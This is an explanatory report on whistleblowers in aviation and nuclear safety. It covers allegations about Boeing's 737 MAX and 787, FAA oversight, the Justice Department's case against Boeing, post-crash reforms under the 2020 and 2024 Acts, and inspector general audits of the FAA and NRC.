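The Senate staff connect his warnings to later defects, including fittings made from the wrong titanium alloy in more than 450 aircraft. The fittings came from the same Italian supplier, by then called Leonardo. This supports his broader claim that Boeing supervised its suppliers poorly, though the wrong alloy is a different fault from the ones he first reported.

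Michael Collins, who spent more than 29 years at the FAA, said that its managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists. The FAA certified the MAX even though at least 13 FAA engineers, a pilot and four managers had raised concerns about how the agency evaluated the design of the aircraft's rudder controls.

Collins's most persuasive example is the 787's lithium-ion battery. An FAA specialist warned of an uncontrolled fire and proposed a steel enclosure that vented outside the aircraft. Managers overruled the specialist and left the approval to Boeing employees with delegated authority. After battery fires, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required such an enclosure.

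Joe Jacobsen, another former FAA engineer, was shocked to learn that MCAS relied on one sensor, and told three FAA managers that this was a serious flaw. He estimated that six to eight of the agency's experienced engineers would have noticed it if someone had briefed them on the design. Hindsight may have made him more confident, since he was speaking after two crashes, but an engineer could have asked what would happen if the sensor failed without predicting the accidents. A third engineer, Michael Dostert, told the committee that the FAA rewarded managers for supporting manufacturers over its own safety engineers.

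**GE Aviation.** Richard Kucera inspected engines for the FAA as a GE employee. He found 20 to 30 discrepancies in an engine for Boeing's 777X, and says GE threatened to fire him for endangering the schedule. He gave the committee a performance plan that mentioned possible termination. The plan confirms the threat to his job, but the reason for it is his interpretation.

In March 2021, Kucera filed an internal complaint that GE wanted him to take responsibility for the condition of engines he was supposed to judge impartially. Six weeks later, managers told him he would also be responsible for the inspection plan for another engine.

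The FAA had its own evidence that pressure was a problem at Boeing. Between May and July 2021, its Boeing oversight office studied the company's delegated unit and interviewed 32 employees. Concerns about undue influence were raised by 35% of survey respondents, close to the 39% in Boeing's own survey five years earlier, although the two surveys may have asked different questions. The office concluded that Boeing's culture appeared to discourage open communication with the FAA.

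In response to the report, Boeing said that employees could raise concerns confidentially or anonymously and were protected from retaliation, according to Flying's *Senate Committee's 737 Max Report Critical of FAA, Boeing*. Ewbank had written in his 2019 complaint that he feared retaliation despite such assurances. He wanted a panel of experts outside Boeing to evaluate ethical concerns about designs because he thought the company's lawyers would try to protect it from liability.

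### Sam Salehpour and Sam Mohawk

Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, complained to the FAA in January 2024 about how Boeing assembled the 787 and 777. His allegations became public in April, and he testified that month to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Pierson and Jacobsen appeared at the same hearing.

Boeing builds the 787's fuselage by joining large carbon-fiber composite sections. Workers must fill any gap wider than about five thousandths of an inch where the sections meet. Salehpour alleged that they instead used excessive force to push the sections together, which made the gaps look acceptable when measured. He thought this could wear out the structure early. He said he had also seen workers jump on 777 parts to make them line up, and that Boeing had moved him off the 787 and threatened him after he raised his concerns.

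Boeing said his claims about the 787's structure were inaccurate and that it was fully confident in the 777. It had put a 787 airframe through 165,000 simulated flights, nearly four times the number in its design life, without finding fatigue. It also said maintenance inspections of hundreds of 787s in service had found no fatigue.

These tests address only part of the allegation. The simulated flights are good evidence that the airframe Boeing tested was durable, but Salehpour alleged that workers had built other aircraft badly. The inspections are more relevant because they cover aircraft that airlines fly, though most were still early in their service lives. The most direct check would be to measure the joins on a sample of finished aircraft without forcing the sections together. The FAA was investigating in April 2024.

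Sam Mohawk, a quality investigator at the Renton factory, filed a complaint with OSHA instead, on June 11, 2024. He alleged that Boeing had lost track of hundreds of 737 parts that did not meet requirements, and that workers had probably installed some of them in new aircraft. He also said Boeing had moved parts to hide them from FAA inspectors before a visit in June 2023. The Senate subcommittee published the allegations a week after he filed them, on the day Boeing's chief executive testified. Boeing said it was reviewing them.

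The claim about lost parts was plausible because the FAA had confirmed a similar one from John Barnett. Inspectors could check it by comparing the records of rejected parts with the parts in storage and those Boeing had scrapped. If Boeing did hide parts before an inspection it knew about, the FAA would also need to make unannounced visits.

Mohawk filed his complaint with OSHA, which has to pass such complaints to the FAA, so the FAA should have received his allegations. Someone there would still have to read the complaint and recognize that it described a possible danger to aircraft in service.

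### The criminal case against Boeing

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The department filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day. Boeing admitted responsibility, agreed to pay about $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation, and promised to improve its fraud prevention. The department would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept its promises.

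The most important evidence came from Boeing's own files. In November 2016, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, told a colleague in an internal chat that MCAS now operated at much lower speeds and that he had therefore unknowingly lied to regulators. Forkner dealt with the FAA staff who decided what training pilots would need. Boeing gave the messages to the Justice Department in early 2019, but the FAA did not receive them until October.

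Whistleblowers also helped the investigation. The FBI interviewed Ewbank, and Pierson gave interviews to the Justice Department. But the charge concerned what Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS. Ewbank had mainly complained about a rejected safety system and Pierson about the factory, so prosecutors could probably have brought the same charge without either of them.

A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021. The judge dismissed two of the six counts before trial, and in March 2022 a jury acquitted him of the other four. He was the only person to stand trial. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. The messages showed that he had eventually learned of the change, but prosecutors also had to prove that he then set out to deceive. The acquittal does not contradict Boeing's admission, because the jury decided only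 whether prosecutors had proved their case against Forkner.

The families of people who died challenged Boeing's agreement because prosecutors had negotiated it without consulting them. In October 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the passengers and crew were victims of Boeing's crime under federal law. In January 2023, Boeing pleaded not guilty, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Boeing Company* page, even though it had accepted responsibility two years earlier. O'Connor found that the department had violated the families' rights but held that he had no authority to change the agreement.

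On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, the door panel blew off the Alaska Airlines 737 MAX. That May, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, attributes this decision to the blowout and other failures. According to *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit appeals court's decision on the families' later challenge, the department's formal reason was narrower: Boeing had failed to design, implement and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. The appeals court's account of the breach does not mention evidence from whistleblowers.

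Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December. He objected to how the parties would choose an independent monitor and to the court's limited role in supervising Boeing. In May 2025, the Justice Department instead agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality measures.

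O'Connor dismissed the charge that November. He called the families' arguments compelling but said he could not block a dismissal just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive*). The appeals court denied the families' petitions on March 31, 2026. In May, it declined to rehear them (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

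The Justice Department defended the 2025 agreement by saying that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Forkner's acquittal made that a reasonable concern, but the case against Boeing was probably much stronger than the case against him, because the company had admitted responsibility in 2021 and had been willing to plead guilty in 2024. The department can refile the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement. So far, neither Boeing nor any of its employees has been convicted of misleading the FAA about MCAS.

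### Whether any warning reached the FAA before the crashes

None of these accounts describes an insider telling the FAA before the first crash that MCAS depended on one sensor, or that Boeing had extended it to lower speeds. The most useful information stayed inside Boeing. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot found that reacting too slowly to a mistaken MCAS activation could be catastrophic. According to the House committee, Boeing did not tell the FAA about this finding because it interpreted the regulations as not requiring it to.

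Some warnings about other problems did reach the FAA in a form it could act on. Bickeboeller's 2014 complaint about the 787 is the clearest example, since the agency investigated and confirmed it. The FAA's own engineers also warned managers about the MAX's rudder controls and the 787's battery. Those managers had the information they needed and rejected the advice, so a better hotline would not have changed their decisions.

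Pierson's June 2018 email would have been useful to the FAA if he had sent it there. He could name the factory, describe the problems and point to Boeing's own production figures. He wrote it almost five months before the Lion Air crash, so inspectors would have had time to visit Renton while the conditions he described still existed. They might have found bad wiring or skipped inspections, but they would have been much less likely to find the flaw in MCAS, because the factory was building the software's sensor arrangement as Boeing had designed it.

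The FAA would have found it harder to act on Ewbank's concern about synthetic airspeed. A company can decline to add a safety feature without breaking a rule, so his concern might not have passed the FAA's screening. A report that MCAS relied on one unchecked sensor would have been more useful, because it would have given the FAA a specific question to ask about a system it was certifying. Ewbank made that criticism in the complaint he filed after the crashes. While he was working on the MAX, the law did not explicitly protect Boeing employees who went to the FAA.

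After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the MCAS software. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Because the FAA already knew about the danger during those months, its judgment of the risk mattered more than whether another insider came forward.

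### What happened to each allegation

| Allegation | Recipient | Time to response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bickeboeller, 2009: 787 suppliers not following design controls | Boeing | Unknown | Boeing removed him from the 787 program before August 2011 |
| Bickeboeller, 2014: violations at a 787 supplier | FAA | Unknown | Substantiated, with a plan to correct the problems |
| FAA engineers, before March 2017: rudder controls on the MAX | FAA managers | Unknown | The FAA certified the aircraft anyway |
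| Pierson, June 2018: unsafe conditions at Renton | Head of the 737 program | 39 days to a meeting | Boeing kept the line running |
| Pierson, December 2018: the same conditions and the Lion Air crash | Boeing's chief executive | 19 days | Boeing's lawyers said its data suggested no hidden safety problems |
| Pierson, March 2019: possible link to both crashes | NTSB | About 15 weeks to an interview | The NTSB said his concerns were outside its role |
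| Ewbank, April 2019: rejected safety system and withheld information | Boeing | Unknown | Boeing gave the complaint to the Justice Department; its own finding is unknown |
| Pierson, September 2019: conditions at Renton | FAA | Within six weeks | Treated as a hotline report; the administrator promised an investigation in December 2019 |
| Kucera, March 2021: pressure on an engine inspector | GE Aviation | Six weeks to a meeting | Managers gave him the conflicting duty he had objected to |
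| Salehpour, January 2024: assembly of the 787 and 777 | FAA | Within three months | Under investigation in April 2024; Boeing disputed the claims |
| Mohawk, June 2024: lost and hidden 737 parts | OSHA | Unknown | Boeing was reviewing the claims in June 2024 |

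## Aviation whistleblower reforms since the 737 MAX crashes

When Curtis Ewbank and Ed Pierson first raised their concerns at Boeing, AIR21 did not mention aircraft manufacturers. Congress added them in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which also addressed pressure on delegated staff and the FAA's treatment of its own engineers. Congress made further changes in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024.

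| Provision | Date | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 Act, section 118 | December 27, 2020 | AIR21 named airlines but not manufacturers |
| 2020 Act, section 107 | December 27, 2020 | Managers pressured employees who did certification work for the FAA |
| 2020 Act, section 113 | December 27, 2020 | FAA specialists lacked a confidential way to report concerns about certification |
| 2020 Act, section 103 | Panel reported in February 2024 | Doubts about the safety culture of manufacturers with delegated authority |
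| 2020 Act, section 102, and the FAA's rule | Rule in effect May 28, 2024 | Manufacturers did not have to run a safety management system |
| 2024 Act, section 370 | May 16, 2024 | Only the Labor Department and the worker could act when an employer disobeyed an order |
| 2024 Act, section 216 | May 16, 2024 | Doubts about the FAA's whistleblower office |

### Protection for manufacturers' employees

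Before 2020, the U.S. Code's *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2015) banned retaliation by an "air carrier or contractor or subcontractor". A contractor was a company that performed safety-sensitive functions for an airline by contract. Factory workers could argue that their employer fit this definition, as John Barnett did, and the argument sometimes worked. OSHA describes a parts maker that counted as a contractor because the FAA regulated it extensively and its compliance was integral to the safety of the airlines that bought its parts. But workers deciding whether to report a defect could not rely on winning that argument later.

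Section 118 of the U.S. *Aircraft Certification Safety and Accountability Act* rewrote the ban on retaliating against aviation whistleblowers. The ban now covers companies that hold FAA certificates for designing or producing aircraft, as well as airlines, and the contractors, subcontractors and suppliers of both. Congress also extended protection from reports about air carrier safety to reports about aviation safety in general. That should help an engineer who objects to the design of an aircraft that no airline flies yet.

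The new protection took effect without a further rule, and OSHA now applies it. However, neither Congress nor the courts have defined "supplier", so it is unclear how far down the supply chain the protection extends. It might not cover a worker at a company that sells metal to a fittings maker, even though the wrong titanium alloy ended up in hundreds of 787s. There is also no public list of companies with design and production certificates, although OSHA can ask the FAA whether an employer holds a certificate.

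The FAA was slow to explain the change clearly to workers. In its public explanation of AIR21, last updated in August 2023, the agency still described the ban as applying to airlines and their contractors and subcontractors, but its definition of covered employees mentioned manufacturers. A Boeing mechanic who read the page more than two and a half years after Congress changed the law could have been unsure whether the ban applied to Boeing.

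### Pressure on delegated staff

Section 107 makes it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with an employee's certification work for the FAA. Interference includes threats and harassment meant to influence the employee's decisions, as well as other duties that conflict with the certification work. The FAA can fine the supervisor personally. Richard Kucera complained of conflicting duties at GE Aviation, but the ban would not have covered his managers because GE makes engines rather than airliners.

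Employees must report interference to a designated office at their own company, which investigates. This has the same drawback as the NRC's requests for information, since the company is investigating its own managers, but the law requires it to pass the report to the FAA.

In 2021, Boeing also separated the administration of its delegated unit from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson for the unit's more than 1,000 members. An expert panel that Congress had ordered in the 2020 Act concluded in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* that these changes had left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Supervisors who controlled engineers' pay also took part in the annual audits of the engineers' work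 for the FAA. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.

In September 2025, the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressured a colleague, who had delegated authority, to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule, even though the colleague had found that the plane did not meet the standards. If the FAA is right, this kind of pressure continued for years after Congress banned it, although the FAA did find out in this case.

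### Reporting channels for FAA engineers and inspectors

Section 113 gave the FAA a year to create a voluntary program for its engineers, inspectors and other specialists to confidentially report safety concerns from certification and oversight. The FAA has since launched a voluntary reporting program for its safety staff.

This helps specialists who are afraid to disagree openly with a manager. It would have done less for the FAA engineers who objected to the MAX's rudder controls and the 787's battery, because their managers already knew about the objections and overruled them. The FAA panel heard of more recent cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's delegated staff, without consulting either. The panel recommended requiring managers to consult the oversight team before deciding a disputed question about the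 rules, though the managers would still make the decision.

The panel also found that FAA employees sometimes informally asked Boeing's delegated staff about matters outside their delegated work, such as how Boeing supervised its suppliers. It told the FAA to make sure its employees did not pressure delegated staff for such information. This is sensible, because an informal request puts delegated staff in a difficult position with Boeing and leaves no clear record that they reported anything. But the FAA then needs another way to learn what they know.

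### Safety management systems

A safety management system is a company's formal process for finding hazards, judging how serious they are, controlling them and checking that the controls work. A 2015 FAA rule requires airlines to have one. In section 102, Congress told the FAA to extend the requirement to companies that both design and build aircraft. The FAA proposed a rule in January 2023 and published the final version in April 2024.

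The rule, part 5 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company to have a confidential system through which employees can report hazards and suggest improvements (section 5.71). Congress also required a code of ethics making clear that safety is the organization's highest priority. Existing manufacturers had up to three years to comply with the rule, so some of these systems may still be incomplete.

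Employees report to the company, which must send the FAA a summary of their reports every six months. Such a system could have recorded Pierson's warnings about the Renton factory and required someone to assess the risk. But the Lion Air crash came less than five months after his first email, so the FAA might not have received a summary by then. A summary also might not have conveyed how serious he thought the problems were.

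Boeing's history gives some idea of what to expect from the rule. In 2009, Boeing told the FAA that it expected only small safety benefits from a formal system, and that companies should ideally adopt such systems voluntarily. It promised to implement one in a 2015 settlement with the FAA, which accepted the system for Boeing's commercial aircraft business in 2020. So the kind of system the new rule would require had already been in place there for several years when the expert panel arrived in 2023.

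### The expert panel's review of Boeing

The panel included specialists from NASA and the FAA. It first met in March 2023 and finished in February 2024. Its members

- read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents,
- analyzed seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions,
- carried out more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each, with employees of Boeing and the FAA.

The interviews took place over 11 weeks, either online or at six Boeing sites. Interviewees ranged from production workers to senior executives and included a board member.

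The panel found that Boeing employees didn't know which reporting system to use for which problem. They doubted that Speak Up, which Boeing had launched in 2019, was anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers. People who filed a report did not always learn the outcome. The panel also found that some employees hesitated to report concerns for fear of retaliation, because the manager who investigated a report could also be in charge of the reporter's performance review, pay and discipline.

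Reporting a problem to a manager can work. The worker who noticed the irregular 787 test in April 2024 told his manager, and Boeing then notified the FAA. But the panel could not verify that Boeing systematically recorded and resolved what employees told their managers. Without such records, the company may never notice that 20 mechanics have each reported the same problem to a different supervisor.

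The panel also found that many employees did not know about the safety management system or what it was for. Boeing counted how many people had completed the training but did not measure whether they had learned anything. The panel asked for evidence that Boeing put safety above all other priorities, and concluded that the evidence did not match Boeing's stated commitment. The panel calculated that product safety determined only about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022.

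Boeing arranged the logistics of the panel's interviews, and some interviewees mentioned that its lawyers had briefed them beforehand. This would be more likely to make people guarded than to make them exaggerate, so it does not explain away the findings about fear. A larger problem is that the panel relied mostly on qualitative methods and did not publish what share of employees distrusted Speak Up or feared retaliation. It had also signed nondisclosure agreements that kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the report. As a result, nobody can repeat the review in a few years to calculate whether trust has improved.

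The panel made 53 recommendations, including more independent investigations and a clearer explanation of how Speak Up protects anonymity. It also wanted every Boeing site to have a confidential, nonpunitive reporting program of the kind that Boeing, the machinists' union and the FAA had agreed on in Washington state. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) and said it was tracking each one, but did not say how many had been completed.

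### The 2024 Act

Section 370 deals with employers who disobey the Labor Department after losing a retaliation case. The department and the worker could already take these employers to court. Now the department and the FAA must also consult each other on how to respond, and the FAA can impose a civil penalty. The law firm NT Lakis puts the maximum penalty at $1.2 million.

Under the U.S. Code, the FAA can use its new penalty in retaliation cases only when someone has failed to comply with a final order. An airline that illegally fired a mechanic and then obeyed an order to rehire her would not face it. Some accounts make the change sound broader. Schweller (2024), in *FAA Reauthorization Act Tweaks Airline Safety Whistleblower Protections*, wrote that the FAA could now penalize companies that retaliate and would work with the Labor Department in deciding retaliation cases. OSHA found retaliation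 in only 13 AIR21 cases from fiscal 2018 to 2023, so the FAA will probably have few chances to impose the penalty, even allowing for workers who win later before a judge.

The FAA already had the power to punish retaliation, and substantial fines for it would probably deter more retaliation than a penalty for disobeying orders.

In section 216, Congress ordered a peer review of the Office of Whistleblower Protection and Aviation Safety Investigations, the FAA office that handles insiders' disclosures. The review could help settle whether the office is as independent as the FAA claims, but it is unclear whether anyone has carried it out.

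### Financial awards and access to trial courts

Whistleblower advocates wanted financial awards for whistleblowers and the right to take a retaliation claim to a federal trial court, but Congress adopted neither. No bill to add either to AIR21 appears to have advanced in 2025 or 2026.

The model for awards is the auto industry, where the law allows the government to pay a whistleblower 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects if they exceed $1 million. In 2021, someone who had reported engine defects at Hyundai and Kia received $24 million. Schweller cites this award in arguing that aviation workers should have the same opportunity. He argues mainly that awards encourage people to report and deter companies from breaking the rules. They would also compensate workers for career damage that is hard to prove in a retaliation case.

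An award that depends on a penalty pays nothing for a warning that prevents a violation, or for a concern like Ewbank's about a safety feature that the rules did not require. Workers might delay reporting a small problem until it could bring a larger penalty, or skip internal channels that could fix it faster. The FAA would probably receive more weak complaints, and its whistleblower office already dismisses nearly 40% of complaints before fact-finding.

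Aviation awards might also be much smaller than the Hyundai and Kia award. If a whistleblower's report had led to the entire $3.1 million fine that the FAA proposed for Boeing in 2025, the auto industry's percentages would give an award of about $310,000 to $940,000. That could still matter a great deal to a mechanic who had lost a job. Congress could reduce the incentive to wait by limiting awards to prompt reports with useful evidence.

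AIR21 lets aviation whistleblowers appeal a final order to a federal court of appeals, contrary to Schweller's claim that they have no right to appeal to a federal court. But unlike nuclear workers, they can't move a case to a trial court after a year without a final decision. With that right, Barnett could have taken his case to a trial court in early 2018, six years before he died.

Employers could object that they might have to defend the same case twice, first at the Labor Department and then in court, and that the cost would push them to settle weak claims. Workers would also face higher costs in court, and a trial judge may know less about aviation than the department's judges do. But workers who did not want to go to court could still wait for the department's decision, and few might use the court option, given that only six nuclear cases moved to federal court in six years. The case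 for adding the option is strong because AIR21's deadlines currently have little force.

### Whether reporting or outcomes changed

Insiders now report more, but the 2020 Act probably isn't the main reason. In 2023, three years after Congress extended AIR21's whistleblower protections to employees of manufacturers, the FAA received only 11 whistleblower reports about Boeing. Reports surged only after the door-plug blowout of January 2024. OSHA's new AIR21 cases fell between fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2023, even though the law covered more workers by then.

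This suggests that legal protection does little by itself if workers don't know about it or don't expect anyone to act. After the blowout, FAA administrator Mike Whitaker asked Boeing's chief executive to send every employee the details of the FAA's hotline, and he did. No statute required this message, but it may have been one of the more effective measures. Its effect can't be separated from that of the publicity about the accident, which happened at about the same time.

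The yearly volume of Speak Up reports, which employees file internally at Boeing, also more than tripled, rising 220% according to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). Whitaker told reporters in June 2024 that more reports can be a sign of an improving safety culture, and that he would have been a little worried without an increase, according to Bloomberg News. His interpretation is reasonable after a year with only 11 reports to the FAA. But a count of reports can't show whether Boeing fixed the problems or whether the people who reported them kept their jobs.

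There is much less evidence about outcomes. An investigation published in The Spokesman-Review, based on accounts from whistleblowers and their advocates, concluded that the changes since the crashes had done little to protect whistleblowers. People with bad experiences are more likely to talk to a reporter, so these accounts may not be typical. OSHA's figures through fiscal 2023 also show no sign that workers had begun to win more often. The FAA's published whistleblower reports end with the same year, before the safety management rule, the 2024 Act and the surge in complaints about Boeing.

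## What inspectors general found when they checked the programs

When workers object to how the NRC or FAA handled a complaint, the office that handled it usually answers the objection too. Workers can go to an inspector general for an outside view. The NRC has its own inspector general, and the one at the Transportation Department (DOT) covers the FAA. Their reports are some of the best evidence of how the agencies treat insiders, because the agencies' own statistics don't measure the quality of investigations.

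### What an inspector general can do

The president appoints inspectors general with the Senate's consent, according to the NRC. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) explains that the NRC's inspector general audits programs, investigates misconduct, and looks into claims that managers failed to deal properly with a safety matter. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, inspectors general have access to their agency's records and can subpoena documents from outsiders, such as a plant's owner. Most cannot force a private citizen to testify.

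Inspectors general also cannot order their agency to do anything. If the NRC and its inspector general disagree about how to fix a problem, the dispute can go to the NRC's chairman, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The head of the audited agency may therefore make the final decision, although Congress and the public can read what the auditors found.

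Inspectors general review a regulator's work but do not take over its job of deciding what is safe. In a recent case, someone alleged that the NRC had abandoned its goal that an accident should damage a reactor's fuel no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. The NRC had approved a change that appeared to let some plants test certain valves every six years instead of every two. The inspector general did not substantiate the allegation or identify an immediate safety issue. But the office found that NRC reviewers had not questioned the lack of risk information in the application, and that the approval did not explain the change well enough for an interested member of the public to follow. The inspector general's findings did not settle whether six years is too long.

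An agency can also fix a problem by loosening a rule, which a critic would dislike. The inspector general found that the NRC gave inconsistent guidance on how long a resident inspector may stay at one plant. One document set a strict seven-year limit, to keep inspectors from becoming too close to the people they inspect, and another allowed exceptions. The NRC resolved this by dropping the strict limit. In September 2025, it raised the general limit to ten years because its staff believed that other safeguards would detect a loss of objectivity.

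### The 2024 audit of the FAA's oversight of Boeing

Congressional committees asked DOT's inspector general in 2021 and 2022 to examine how the FAA oversees production of the 737 and 787. The inspector general published the results in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). From July 2022 to August 2024, auditors reviewed three years of FAA audits, visited Boeing's factories in Washington and South Carolina, and interviewed FAA inspectors, Boeing, its fuselage supplier, an engineers' union and people who had complained.

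The FAA had done over 300 audits in three years, far more than the 54 its rules required. But final assembly of the two models involves more than 6,800 processes. If each audit covered one process, checking them all at that rate would take more than half a century. Inspectors largely chose what to look at, and some chose areas they already knew. They also rarely worked outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, so they missed jobs that Boeing does when fewer people are around, such as pressurizing the aircraft. A complaint from a night-shift mechanic might be the FAA's only independent source on those jobs.

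The auditors also examined 34 allegations that someone had put undue pressure on Boeing employees who do certification work for the FAA. Boeing investigates these allegations itself, and the FAA decides whether to accept its conclusions. The FAA had closed 14 of the 34 allegations after an average of 335 days and had been reviewing the other 20 for an average of more than 454 days.

Boeing and the FAA both caused delays. Until June 2023, when it published new procedures, Boeing took almost six months on average to report an allegation. It then reported within seven days but still left out details the FAA needed to judge its investigations, so the FAA had to request them in writing and wait. The FAA had required those details since September 2022 but had not enforced the requirement. In September 2023, the agency added a second internal review to make its decisions more consistent, which extended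 the time allowed from 30 days to 75.

In August 2023, FAA managers asked to let Boeing's employees resume issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval before delivery. The FAA had taken over this job for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Managers overseeing the FAA's inspectors thought Boeing's employees were most likely to face pressure at this last inspection. But the managers who supported the request did not know that another FAA group had open investigations into alleged pressure on those employees. They argued that nobody could tell whether Boeing's reforms had worked until its employees were doing the inspections again. That is partly true, but the open allegations were also evidence about the reforms, which the managers had not seen. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when the door-plug blowout happened.

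The auditors made 16 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them. It set these target dates:

| Target date | Recommendations | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1 | Making Boeing report pressure allegations in enough detail |
| September 2025 | 7 | Criteria for returning delegated authority, and faster handling of pressure allegations |
| March 2026 | 3 | A structured plan for audits of Boeing |
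| September 2027 | 4 | Better computer systems for planning audits and tracking violations |
| March 2028 | 1 | Training inspectors on the new guidance and systems |

In 2024, the auditors classified all 16 recommendations as "resolved but open", meaning the FAA had proposed acceptable actions but had not finished them. The target dates for 11 of the recommendations had passed by April 2026, but it is unclear how many of those the FAA has completed.

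### Reviews of the FAA's complaint offices

In an older audit, DOT's inspector general also examined how the FAA handled complaints referred by DOT's hotline. The auditors told the FAA to have someone clearly independent of each complaint review it. They also wanted written guidance to make the reviews thorough and ensure that the FAA corrected every problem it confirmed. The FAA's current hotline rules require an independent reviewer for complaints against FAA employees, but not for complaints against only an airline or manufacturer.

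The review that the FAA administrator requested in January 2021 covered the Office of Audit and Evaluation, which dismisses many safety complaints before fact-finding. The Department of Transportation OIG concluded that the office follows standards for investigative practice, but it also found shortcomings. The conclusion is somewhat reassuring after the Senate committee's criticism. But one aim of the review was to compare the office's investigations of FAA employees' disclosures with those standards, and meeting them in those cases doesn't guarantee that a Boeing mechanic's complaint gets the same care. The conclusion also doesn't resolve Tom Devine's objection that the administrator has the final say.

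The Office of Audit and Evaluation is supposed to investigate the FAA's failures impartially, but it also presents the FAA's side to outside auditors, which could cause a conflict. It is the agency's liaison for outside audits and investigations, according to the FAA's *Office of Audit and Evaluation* page, and its director signed the FAA's response to the Boeing audit.

### Ten years of letters to the NRC

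The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into Counterfeit, Fraudulent, and Suspect Items* (2022) found that one person had raised safety concerns for ten years without the NRC ever processing them as an allegation. The inquiry deals with parts that imitate or misrepresent a genuine product.

The person wrote letters and emails, phoned, and spoke to staff at public meetings. Most of the concerns were about counterfeit parts at Seabrook, a plant in New Hampshire, but the person also alleged bad welds at two construction sites, Vogtle and Summer. NRC staff decided that none of this met the definition of an allegation. They asked for specifics, which the person apparently did not provide, and sent at least 18 letters from 2014 onward. But they never consulted an allegation coordinator or took the concerns to an Allegation Review Board. A coordinator found out in 2018 after being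 accidentally copied on a draft reply, and began storing the correspondence in a "non-allegation" file.

The staff may have had reason to be skeptical, because a claim that most nuclear plants contain counterfeit parts is hard to investigate without details. However, the NRC's manual advises staff to take unclear cases to the board, and they seem to have relied mainly on one employee's judgment instead. A regional official told the inspector general that the NRC might have become "too comfortable" with this correspondent.

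The general claim was also more credible than the NRC had suggested in its replies. The inspector general's investigators sampled one plant in each of the NRC's four regions and found evidence of counterfeit parts in use at one of the four. An NRC source also described two counterfeit components that had failed at other plants. In one case, the shaft of an emergency water pump snapped soon after installation. The licensee did not report the failure to the NRC because it believed the reporting rule applied only to counterfeits discovered before installation. These cases do not prove that Seabrook had counterfeit parts. But the NRC had assured the correspondent in 2014 that Seabrook's corrective action program would deal with any counterfeit parts, and the inspector general learned that the program did not track them.

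The NRC sets no threshold for allegations, but staff must first decide whether a concern is an allegation, and that decision can act as a threshold. Concerns that staff reject at this step never enter the allegation process, so the substantiation rate doesn't measure how many of them were right. The inspector general also criticized the NRC's brochure and public answers about allegations for not mentioning that a concern may not qualify as an allegation.

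In April 2022, the NRC's top staff official replied in *Response to the Office of the Inspector General's Special Inquiry* (Dorman, 2022) that counterfeit parts posed no immediate safety concern and that any failures they caused would increase risk only slightly. He said staff would assess whether the NRC's allegations web page should better explain what happens to concerns that do not qualify as allegations. A better explanation would help the public know what to expect, but it would not stop staff from misclassifying concerns. Requiring a coordinator to approve every classification would address that more directly.

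### Whistleblowers inside the regulators

The NRC tells nuclear plants not to discourage employees from speaking up, but it neglected a legal duty to its own employees. Since 2012, federal law has required government employees' nondisclosure agreements to state that they do not override the right to report wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. In 2024, at a senator's request, the inspector general checked whether the NRC complied.

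The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* (2024) found that more than 1,800 employees had signed agreements about classified information before July 2013, when the standard form gained the required anti-gag wording. The NRC could have fixed this by emailing its staff, but the inspector general found no sign that it had, so the agency could not enforce those agreements. The wording was also missing from the three memoranda and one template that the NRC used with other agencies, and from a security form it was updating. The inspector general traced the omission partly to a 2012 memo from the NRC's lawyers that did not expressly mention the requirement. NRC management generally agreed with the findings and with recommendations to notify employees, correct the form and issue guidance on reviewing agreements. The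 inspector general warned of a possible chilling effect but did not identify anyone who had kept quiet because of the missing wording.

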